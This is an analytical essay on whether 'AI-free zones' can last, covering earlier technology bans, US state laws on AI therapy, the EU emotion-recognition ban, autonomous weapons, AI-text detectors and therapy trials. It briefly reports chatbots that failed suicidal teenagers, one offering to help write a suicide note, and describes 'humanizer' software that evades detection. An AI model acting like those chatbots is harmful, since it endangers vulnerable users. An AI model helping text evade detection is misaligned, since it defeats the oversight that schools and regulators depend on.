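Another study offers a rough comparison for the city bans. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* describes research on all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003, which found that Congress cut, changed or ended them more often when control passed from one party to the other. Patashnik, citing research by the same scholars and a colleague, put the chance of outright termination at about 1% a year in a programme's first decade. The chance that it would end or change was 4% to 5% a year.

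Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021. If those 23 bans had ended and changed at the same rates as federal spending programmes for six years, one or two would have ended by now, and five or six would have either ended or changed. New Orleans repealed its ban and San Francisco amended its own. Other bans may have changed unnoticed, and city ordinances differ from federal spending programmes, but the known losses are about what one would expect of ordinary laws. The city bans look fragile mainly in comparison with the polygraph Act and GINA, which have been unusually durable.

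Lawmakers can also retreat from exclusions more easily than from most of the laws in this research. Ragusa argues that repeals are hard partly because lawmakers must either keep a law or go back to the old position, with no room to trade. With an exclusion, they can nearly always compromise on a licensing scheme. New Orleans and Virginia could allow searches under conditions, and a councillor could vote for that while still claiming to protect privacy.

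### How far nine cases can go

The nine cases cannot settle the eight claims because several of the claims overlap. The national rules are mostly the older ones, and most of them also put little burden on those they restrict. The three exclusions that ended also involved the same technology in the same period. New Orleans and Virginia both retreated from theirs in 2022 amid the same concern about crime, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

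The cases are also ones that lawyers, reporters and scholars chose to write about. A ban that a town forgot would leave little trace, and so would one that everyone obeyed without complaint. Missing the forgotten bans makes exclusions look more durable than they are, while missing the obeyed ones has the opposite effect. Six of the nine cases are American, and in a country with fewer layers of government, police would have fewer agencies outside the ban to ask for help.

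The most serious problem with comparing these exclusions is that they differ in age. The polygraph Act has lasted 38 years almost unchanged, but nobody could have known that it would in 1995, when it was as old as San Francisco's facial recognition ban is now. San Francisco's ban will not be 38 years old until 2057.

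## AI-free zones: definitions, proposals and laws in force

San Francisco's ban covers only facial recognition, and people broadly agree on what that is. Artificial intelligence is much harder to define. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A spam filter fits that definition, and so does the software that ranks results when a lawyer searches for old cases. A courthouse that banned AI in this sense would have to give up such tools, which few people have in mind when they call for human judges.

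An AI-free zone is an area of life, a decision or a place from which a rule bars AI. A workable rule has to name the tasks it covers as well as the technology, as the polygraph Act does.

People use the phrase "AI-free" for four kinds of rule:

- An AI-free place is somewhere nobody may use AI for anything, such as an exam hall.
- A human-decision rule lets AI advise but requires a person to decide.
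- A no-input rule forbids AI to contribute to a decision at all, even with a summary or a draft.
- A no-impersonation rule lets AI do the work but forbids anyone to present it as a human being or a qualified professional.

Only AI-free places and no-input rules keep AI out. Under a human-decision rule, AI can take part in every step but the last. A no-impersonation rule bars only false claims about what the AI is, so a chatbot may do the whole job as long as users know it is a chatbot.

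### A judge, a therapist and a school

Suppose a judge sentencing a burglar asks a chatbot for a two-page summary of a 400-page file, reads it and writes the sentence herself. She has kept to a human-decision rule, but if the summary left out a doctor's letter, she could not take the letter into account. Villegas-Galaviz and Fernández-Fernández argue in *The untouchables for AI* that judges often find it difficult to contradict a model that proposes a verdict. A summary proposes no verdict, so the judge has less reason to be on her guard. A no-input rule would forbid the summary, though she might be the only person who knew she had broken the rule. Making the courthouse AI-free would not help if she used the chatbot at home.

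A therapist who lets software write his session notes is in a similar position, because he will rely on them when he plans the next session. Illinois allows this, on conditions, but forbids therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". If a client says that she feels hopeless and the software writes it down, it is keeping a record, but if it notes that she sounded hopeless when she didn't say so, it has probably detected a mental state. The word "hopeless" in the notes could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on whether the client said it or the software inferred it.

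A school that bans chatbots but uses software to mark essays is not an AI-free place. Its ban applies to pupils but not staff, much as San Francisco's facial recognition ban applies to city departments but not shops. The ban may still make sense, because it is meant to make pupils do their own writing, and automated marking doesn't interfere with that. But if no teacher checks the grades, the school doesn't meet even the weaker rule that a human must make the decisions.

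| Case | AI-free place | Human-decision rule | No-input rule | No-impersonation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's summary | Broken only if she uses it in court | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Therapist's notes | Broken | Kept | Broken if he uses them to plan treatment | Kept |
| School's marking | Broken | Kept only if a teacher sets the grade | Broken | Kept unless pupils think a teacher wrote the comments |

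### Sanctuaries and zones

A 2023 essay in The Conversation proposed a right to "AI-free sanctuaries", out of concern that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. It set out four provisional articles. Anyone could opt out of AI in sensitive areas for as long as they chose. Nobody would lose money or social standing by opting out. Everyone would have a right to a final decision by a human. Public authorities, working with civil society and companies, would decide which areas and groups need protection, with education, health and children as likely candidates.

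The author wrote that sanctuaries, despite the name, mean regulating AI more strongly, not prohibiting it. The opt-out is a consent rule, so the technology stays in place for everybody else. The ban on penalizing people who opt out would be the hardest part to put into practice. If a hospital uses AI to sort patients and keeps one nurse for anyone who refuses, those patients may wait longer unless the hospital hires more nurses.

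The same essay did call for some outright prohibitions, including one on AI-powered internet search, because the technology was not ready. AI answers are now an ordinary part of web search. A zone justified by the technology's current faults needs review as the technology changes.

*AI Contextual Framework* (Xie, 2025), a short outline of a doctoral project at University College Dublin, sorts uses of AI into three zones. In "adaptation zones", such as supply chains and machine maintenance, organisations may use AI broadly. In "non-adaptation zones", such as psychotherapy and palliative care, AI must not replace human judgment. In "hybrid zones", which include medical diagnosis and educational assessment, AI may support human decisions but never take them over.

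Xie's two stricter zones are hard to tell apart, because a person keeps the final judgment in both. The therapist's note-taking software could fit either. Xie acknowledges that the boundaries are ambiguous and leaves open who would assign an activity to a zone and how to settle disputes. A legislature would have to answer those questions, because a therapist needs to know whether the software is legal before buying it.

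### Respect for the person affected

Villegas-Galaviz and Fernández-Fernández base their case for limits partly on Amazon's practice of rating and dismissing delivery drivers by algorithm. One driver learned from an automated email that she had lost her job. They argue that losing a job disrupts a person's life so badly that an employer owes the worker respectful attention and a chance to speak, which such an email doesn't provide. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) makes a similar argument for credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services. It adds that people should be able to get an explanation of an automated decision and challenge it.

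There is some evidence that other people share this view. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of how to choose who receives a donated kidney, most participants wanted a human to make the final decision. They worried that AI would make errors, be biased against marginalised groups and lack empathy. Some welcomed the subjectivity of human decisions, while others liked AI because they expected it to be objective, and many accepted that human moral judgment has flaws too.

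The argument from respect does not depend on AI making mistakes, so better AI doesn't weaken it. But it supports a right to a hearing more than it supports keeping AI out. A manager might read an AI report on late deliveries, then meet the driver and hear that her van kept breaking down before making a decision. The driver has had the attention she was owed, even though AI contributed to the decision. Another manager might approve 200 dismissals in an afternoon without reading any of them. He would technically comply with a rule requiring human decisions, but none of the 200 drivers would have had a hearing.

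### The case against fixed zones

Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the state's law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. The foundation is libertarian and generally opposes this kind of regulation, but its objection applies to any fixed zone. Advocates of AI-free zones tend to compare AI with an attentive human professional, but someone who faces a six-month wait or can't afford a therapist may otherwise get no treatment. Villegas-Galaviz and Fernández-Fernández, who themselves want limits, say it can be irresponsible not to use AI where it makes a diagnosis more precise.

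The reply is that chatbots have already done harm in this area. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026), the sponsors of two new laws cite parents whose teenage children died by suicide after long conversations with AI companions. The parents told Congress that the systems had failed to direct their children to crisis services, and one chatbot had offered to help write a suicide note. These cases show that some products were dangerous, but not whether a carefully tested one would be better than no care, which is what matters to a person on a waiting list.

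Lawmakers can exempt research from a ban so that researchers can collect that evidence. Vermont's 2026 law, which DHInsights quotes, allows AI to provide mental health services in a study approved by an ethics or privacy board. Colorado has a similar exemption. A company could therefore test a therapy chatbot in either state, though neither legislature would have to change its law if the results were good.

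### AI therapy in American law

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which came into force in August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Legislators passed the act unanimously, according to the state's licensing department, IDFPR (2025).

The Act also restricts what therapists may do with AI:

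- They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent treatment decisions or detect emotions.
- They may let it draft a treatment plan, but only if they review and approve the plan.
- They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes. If they record or transcribe a session, the client must first agree in writing to the use of AI.

A single Act therefore applies a no-input rule to the conversation and a human-decision rule to the treatment plan. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the restrictions on therapists do not bind psychiatrists. The Act also exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that is not presented as therapy. After a hearing, the department can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation, but the Act does not give clients a right to sue.

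Other states soon followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans by November 2026. Moen's survey for an app company, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), covers only statutes he had read in official sources and lists six states. It omits Colorado and Maine and includes Utah, which allows such chatbots but regulates them.

| State | In force | What companies may not do |
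|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed to give mental health care, or claim that AI can give it |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Offer mental health services that no professional provides, outside approved studies |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional |
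| Maine | July 2026 | Offer AI therapy without a licensed professional |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts |

Moen gives June 2026 as the start date of Rhode Island's law, but *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives January 2027.

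The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) controls what companies claim about their systems and how licensed therapists use them. It is narrower than the ban on AI therapy chatbots that Becker's Behavioral Health describes, and for companies it is closer to a rule against impersonation. It exempts tools for journaling, mood monitoring, coaching and breathing exercises if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. Therapists may use a chatbot in a session if they take part live.

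Tennessee's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, and Moen reports that people can sue there under consumer protection law. Nevada can fine companies up to $15,000, but licensing boards deal with therapists who break the rules. Nevada also forbids public schools to use AI for the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists and social workers, but the marking software in the earlier example would be lawful there.

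The main gap in these laws is the general-purpose chatbot. Nevada's ban on offering such systems covers only those "specifically programmed" to provide care. A person who describes a panic attack to a general-purpose chatbot may get much the same conversation as a therapy app would offer, and the company has a good argument that it never offered therapy. This substitute for the barred product was in wide use before any of these laws passed.

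Some states regulate that substitute by requiring disclosure. Moen counts 12 laws in 11 states on "companion" chatbots, which generally require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a referral to crisis services when a user mentions suicide. Rhode Island's law requires the notice at the start of a session and at least every three hours after that. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI before first use, after seven days without use and whenever a user asks.

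Existing licensing law may also cover chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Pennsylvania has sued over Character.AI chatbots that posed as psychiatrists (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in mental health care on 30 September 2026, after it had passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Senator Padilla's office had said the bill drew a clear line, under which AI could be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself".

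### Reading emotions at work and in school

The European Union bars the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal blog post, argues that the ban matters in schools because the software can offer only a probability about a student's inner state, yet that estimate can directly affect the student's daily life.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban on emotion recognition applies only when a company sells, deploys or uses an AI system that infers emotions at work or in education. Uses for medical or safety reasons are exempt. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) notes that employers were already monitoring emotions in some workplaces, so the ban addressed an existing practice.

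Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff, but it may use it on callers. Software that detects tiredness in a pilot is lawful because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. The Commission also reads the ban as covering only emotion recognition based on biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. An employer could therefore analyse the wording of staff emails to find out who is unhappy without breaching this ban, though data protection law would still apply.

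The ban has applied since February 2025. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Illinois, a therapist who lets AI detect a client's emotions risks a fine of $10,000.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, states that such weapons already exist and that the central problem is that their users probably won't know who or what they will strike. In August 2026 the Committee and the UN Secretary-General jointly repeated their call for binding rules "with even greater urgency", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

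The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva that November but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. But the Convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from a few powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons.

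The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. That is a human-decision rule, and its strength would depend on which decision a person has to make. Suppose a commander sends drones to attack any armoured vehicle they find in a valley over the next six hours. She has decided to use force, but if the drones find an armoured ambulance, nobody has decided whether to hit it. A rule that required a person to approve each target would stop that strike only if the person had time to check what the vehicle was.

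Governments have made similar promises about nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. Neither promise has a penalty or a means of inspection, and neither bars AI from analysing the radar and satellite data a president would see. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning would depend on that analysis even more than the judge depends on her summary.

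### Private rules

Organisations can also make such rules for themselves. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model for distributing humanitarian aid. Under its developers' rule, the model may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Users set the weight of each consideration, so they can see why the model ranked one family above another. The developers do not treat human oversight as a guarantee, and their rule can still leave a family without aid. If an agency can help 500 families and the software ranks a family 900th, that family will get nothing unless a reviewer moves it up, even though nobody has rejected it.

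The music site Bandcamp went further in January 2026 and barred recordings made wholly or largely with AI. This is closer to a no-input rule, but musicians must still judge how much AI is too much. Software that removes hiss from an old tape is presumably acceptable, and a song generated from a one-line prompt is not. A singer who writes her own words and has AI compose the backing falls somewhere in between.

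### Evidence of compliance

No regulator or researcher appears to have published figures on compliance with these rules, most of which are under two years old. Illinois's department can investigate suspected violations, but the Act doesn't require it to report how many it finds.

Breaches of the marketing rules should be the easiest to find, because companies have to advertise to the public. Jared Moore, a Stanford University researcher who has studied AI in therapy, told reporters that the deceptive marketing of these tools was "very obvious", in a story carried by the Daily Herald. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that enforcement would be simple. He asked whether a company could comply just by putting a disclaimer on its website, or whether Illinois would penalise any chatbot that describes itself as a therapist. The ban would change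 less if a disclaimer were enough, since adding one costs almost nothing.

Rules on what professionals do in private are much harder to check. A client cannot tell whether her therapist got her treatment plan from a chatbot. Rhode Island's law on companion chatbots requires developers to report to the attorney general each year how often their suicide protocols were triggered. These reports will show how often users in distress turned to chatbots, but not whether the companies missed any of them.

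## Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Most laws that keep AI out of therapy are less than two years old, so they cannot yet show whether AI-free zones last. Supporters can argue from the older exclusions instead. Lawmakers have barred technologies from one area of life before, and some of those bars have held for decades, so a bar on AI could hold too. The argument needs four premises:

1. The past exclusions are a fair comparison for AI.
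2. A rule can say what counts as AI, and somebody can detect a breach.
3. The people bound by the rule can bear to do without AI.
4. People and organisations outside the rule will not make it pointless.

If one of these fails for a particular zone, the older exclusions lend that zone little support.

### Is AI too general to compare with a polygraph?

A polygraph has one use, while AI can write, translate, plan and diagnose. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argues in his book *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies spread by default. Societies have delayed some of them, as the Ottoman Empire did with the printing press until 1727, but in his account none kept them out permanently. If he is right, the polygraph Act's survival is little evidence that similar limits on AI would last.

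A society can bar a technology from one use while relying on it elsewhere. Cities close some streets to cars, and schools keep phones out of exam halls. The Ottomans kept a whole technology out of their empire, which is much harder than keeping AI out of criminal sentencing.

This reply works, but AI's generality still makes a rule against it easier to break. An employer who wanted a polygraph test had to hire an examiner with a machine. A therapist has AI on her phone and probably in her word processor, so she can break a rule without buying anything. On the other hand, an exclusion may cost AI companies less than the polygraph Act cost examiners, who lost most of their trade. A company that sells a general chatbot would lose very little of its business if one profession stopped using it.

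The past exclusions also differ in how closely the technologies resemble AI. Few people wanted to clone a child, and few employers wanted their workers' DNA. Facial recognition is much closer to AI, because it is software that works, keeps improving, and is easy to get from somebody else. Its exclusions also have the worst record. California, New Orleans and Virginia all lost theirs within about three years, though San Francisco and the European Union have kept theirs. Anyone who cites the polygraph Act's 38 years as a precedent for AI-free zones has to explain why they would last as the polygraph exclusion has, when several facial recognition exclusions did not.

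### Technologies that people gave up

Some researchers have studied technologies that governments or companies slowed or abandoned, rather than barred from one area of life. Nuclear weapons are a common comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Some also take the plan as a sign that a new technology can briefly make ambitious proposals possible.

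Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many more technologies that were abandoned or never pursued. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The motives were often not noble. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, and cost was one reason the nuclear-powered aircraft was abandoned. In England, nobody pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. That mistaken belief apparently had a much larger effect than the real bans on cloning children, which probably had almost none.

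Maas argues that successful restraint is easily overlooked because the weapons that states dropped become footnotes or leave no record. When people notice an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. Abandoned AI systems may be overlooked too. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which draws on a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, found that developers drop systems for many reasons, including ethical ones, and describes these cases as underexplored.

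These examples weaken the claim that people always build and use whatever they can. But most of them involve technologies that someone chose not to finish, whereas AI is already in daily use. Maas also names conditions that made restraint easier in the past: long development with no profit along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. In 2022, he judged that these were absent or weaker for AI.

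In a study of six cases, the author looked for closer comparisons with AI, choosing technologies that had similar commercial and political forces behind them, similar reasons for holding back, and a protest movement. The six were experiments in cooling the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and genetically modified crops. The author rejected electricity and the printing press because lone inventors drove their development, rather than rich companies and rival states.

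For each case, the author estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of restraint. The estimates run from 1–10 points for stricter international rules on CFCs to 40–70 points for some of Britain's 2019 climate policies. The estimate for Europe's pause on approving new genetically modified crops was 30–50 points.

These figures are one person's guesses after two to four hours of research per case. The author acknowledged this and disclosed having taken part in AI protests. Protesters got at least part of what they wanted in all six cases, so the study cannot show how often protest fails. It also mostly concerns limits on a whole technology rather than on one use. The CFC case does resemble the exclusions, because the chemical company DuPont came to support a treaty once it saw a profit in substitutes, much as publishers of written honesty tests gained from the polygraph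 Act.

### Catching people who use AI

Lawmakers can avoid defining AI too broadly by naming the forbidden task, as the polygraph Act does. Breaches are harder to detect with AI than with polygraphs, because people know when they have taken a polygraph test but may not know that AI wrote a letter they are reading.

Detectors of AI text have improved quickly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave leading AI models one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts.

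Gemini's rates are far better than the polygraph's. If 50 of 1,000 students hand in AI-written essays, a test that is right 95% of the time would wrongly accuse about 47 honest students. At Gemini's rates, a school would catch 48 or 49 of the 50 and wrongly accuse about one honest student in every ten such groups.

But that calculation assumes that the cheats don't try to hide their use of AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite 642 abstracts of academic papers, then put the AI versions through a "humanizer", which is software that rewords text to escape detection. Pangram and a rival detector, GPTZero, flagged fewer than 4% of the reworded abstracts. If all 50 students used such a tool, the school might catch two.

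The detectors also flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that AI had only polished, so under a strict policy an honest writer who used AI to tidy her prose would be at greater risk of punishment than a cheat who used a humanizer. The study tested an older version of Pangram, and newer detectors may do better. Karr and colleagues advise institutions to treat a score as weak evidence and to look at drafts, revision histories and the writer's explanation.

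Even with an accurate detector, a legislature would have to decide how much AI editing to forbid, or say that editing doesn't matter. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a text as AI prose if an AI changed about 2% of the words, while Pangram requires heavier editing.

People can also take an AI's ideas and write them up themselves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI's ideas 98% of the time in stories that people had written from an AI's plot, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time.

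Enforcement is more likely to work against sellers, who have to advertise, than against private users. For private users, requiring records may work better than any detector. San Francisco's police revealed their banned face searches in a report that the law required them to write.

### When the barred tool beats people

Lie detectors had no scientific support for screening workers, so employers lost little by giving them up and buying questionnaires instead. But if an AI system makes better decisions than the professionals it could replace, a rule against it leads to worse decisions, and the difference grows as the technology improves.

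Some exclusions have survived even though the barred tool was accurate, such as Canada's rule on Huntington's tests and GINA's bar on identifying a culprit by DNA. Most people lose little from either. Tournament chess is a clearer example. Computers have been stronger than the best humans for about two decades, but organisers forbid players to consult them because players and spectators want a contest between people. Exams can exclude AI for a similar reason, since a teacher wants to know what the pupil can do. That reason doesn't carry over to therapy, because patients go to a therapist to get better.

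The recent evidence on therapy is mixed. The most favourable result comes from *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), which tested a product from the company Limbic that adds clinical reasoning to ordinary chatbots. In the trial, 227 people had a live session with a licensed therapist, an ordinary chatbot or a chatbot with Limbic's addition. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts, without knowing who had produced them, on a standard scale of skill in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

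Limbic's system scored higher than the licensed therapists and 43% higher than the ordinary chatbots. But the company had an interest in the outcome, and Emora Health, which provides mental health care to children, notes that the trial covered only adults and only text. The scores also measured skill in a session rather than recovery. A year earlier, clinicians in a study described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025) had rated a human therapist above ChatGPT, though they compared only one transcript from each.

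AI has less of an advantage in trials that measure symptoms. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a trial of 263 adults in Sweden. Most took a nine-week online course with weekly written feedback from either a human therapist or an AI whose messages a psychologist checked before they were sent. The others took the course without feedback or were put on a waiting list.

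Patients in both feedback groups improved by a similar amount. Those with AI feedback ended 1.15 points worse on a 68-point anxiety scale, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a result up to 3.3 points worse. Because the plausible range went beyond that limit, they could not conclude that AI feedback was as good. The trial had also stopped early, with little more than half the planned number of patients.

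The study also found no sign that feedback of either kind worked better than taking the course alone. Banning the AI might therefore have left these patients no worse off, but so might removing the therapists.

AI therapy seems to help some people. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), although critical of the field, cites a trial of 210 people in which the chatbot Therabot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, which pools earlier trials, found a moderate benefit for depression across ten studies and none for anxiety across eight. Most such research excludes people who are severely ill or at high risk, according to *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, and mistakes are most dangerous for those patients.

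Researchers have not yet shown that AI therapists help patients recover better than human ones do. But the trials tested models weaker than today's, and a law meant to last for decades must hold up if the evidence changes. Canada's insurance rule and GINA don't deny anyone a better treatment, so they are weak evidence of how long voters would accept a law that did.

### Rivals outside the rule

Outsiders can undermine an exclusion by outcompeting the people who obey it. This danger is large for weapons, moderate for businesses and small for many public services. An army that gives up autonomous weapons may lose to one that keeps them. But a court in Illinois keeps its criminal cases even if a court in another state works faster, and a school that bans chatbots from exams still awards its own grades.

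Outsiders can also supply the barred tool, as the police in Leander did for detectives in Austin. This is a greater threat to AI-free zones, because anyone with a phone can reach a chatbot.

There is some evidence that a national rule doesn't merely move the technology abroad. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives the example of nuclear power. American regulators tightened their rules until new plants became uneconomical, and no US reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. The rules applied only in the United States, yet other countries still build reactors with designs from before 1970. Innovation tends to cluster in a few places and doesn't easily move when one of them closes.

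AI Impacts adds, however, that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Chatbots that can hold a therapeutic conversation already exist, and a company can send a copy anywhere. Governments have some leverage over the few companies that make the leading models and the chips that run them. That leverage may shrink, because the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The paper mainly warns that governments will lose the power to halt dangerous AI development. The same trend would weaken a ban on a single use, because a state would have no company to fine when a patient runs a chatbot on his own computer.

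But an exclusion does not have to stop everyone. The polygraph Act has held although governments went on testing.

### A law that bars AI from psychotherapy

Suppose a state passes a law, stricter than any now in force, under which nobody may offer psychotherapy through AI and licensed therapists may not use AI for any part of a client's treatment. Elena has panic attacks and faces a five-month wait for a therapist. Daniel, a therapist, spends ten hours a week writing feedback to patients on an online course.

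The history gives more reason for confidence in the ban on companies than in the ban on therapists. The ban on companies resembles the polygraph Act, which shut down a trade whose sellers were easy to find. The ban on therapists looks more like San Francisco's facial recognition ban, since professionals have to give up something useful that they can get elsewhere in seconds.

**Detection.** The state could find companies that advertise AI therapy, but Daniel's patients probably could not tell that he was using AI. In the Swedish trial, patients rated who wrote their feedback on a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). Those who got AI feedback but were told a person wrote it were unsure, with an average answer of 35. Those who got human feedback but were told AI wrote it averaged 30. The licensing board could run Daniel's messages through a detector, but it would have to give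 confidential records to an outside company, and he could use a humanizer to evade it.

Written feedback takes about 20 minutes per patient each week, so Daniel can guide 30 people in his ten hours. If an AI drafted the messages and he needed two minutes to check each one, he could guide 300. The law would leave the other 270 without his feedback. Judging by the Swedish result, they might lose little, but the law could look cruel if a company had better evidence of a benefit. The loss would matter less to patients who prefer a human's feedback. Before the Swedish trial began, 49% of participants said they would rather have feedback from a human, 13% preferred an AI's and 37% did not mind.

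Elena can open a general chatbot tonight. Or she could talk to a chatbot character named "Psychologist", which claims to be skilled at listening and showing empathy. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) found it within a few clicks. The state could probably act against the character because of its name, but would have a weak case against the general chatbot. If Limbic's results are right, the law would then have removed the more skilful specialised systems and left Elena with the less skilful general ones.

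Some of the choices that the state's drafters face have a clear precedent, and others don't.

| Drafting choice | What happened with earlier exclusions | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Define the forbidden task, not "AI" | The polygraph Act's wording reaches devices invented after 1988 | Favoured |
| Forbid therapists to use AI output that others obtained | The polygraph Act and GINA closed this route, while Pittsburgh left it open | Favoured |
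| Make a breach visible to clients or inspectors | Workers notice a polygraph, but suspects rarely learn of a face search | Favoured |
| Avoid an automatic end date | California's and Louisiana's rules lapsed | Favoured, unless renewal rides on a bill that must pass |
| Let clients sue | Workers barely used this right in Illinois for 25 years, then brought many suits | Undecided |
| Pass the law in one state or wait for Congress | National rules have lasted better than state and city limits on facial recognition, but state lie detector laws have lasted for decades too | Undecided |
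| Allow AI drafts that a therapist approves | None of the older exclusions tested such a rule | Undecided |

Allowing AI drafts would let Daniel help 300 people instead of 30. In the Swedish trial, a licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and changed none of them. The drafts may have been good enough to need no changes, or the checking may have become a formality, and a regulator could not tell which from the record.

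Drafters also have to decide what happens if AI therapy turns out to be better. They could copy Australia's cloning Act, which has regular reviews but no end date. A therapy law like this would not lapse if a busy legislature failed to renew it, and clinical trials could supply the evidence for each review. But Australia's reviewers have never faced thousands of patients asking for the barred treatment.
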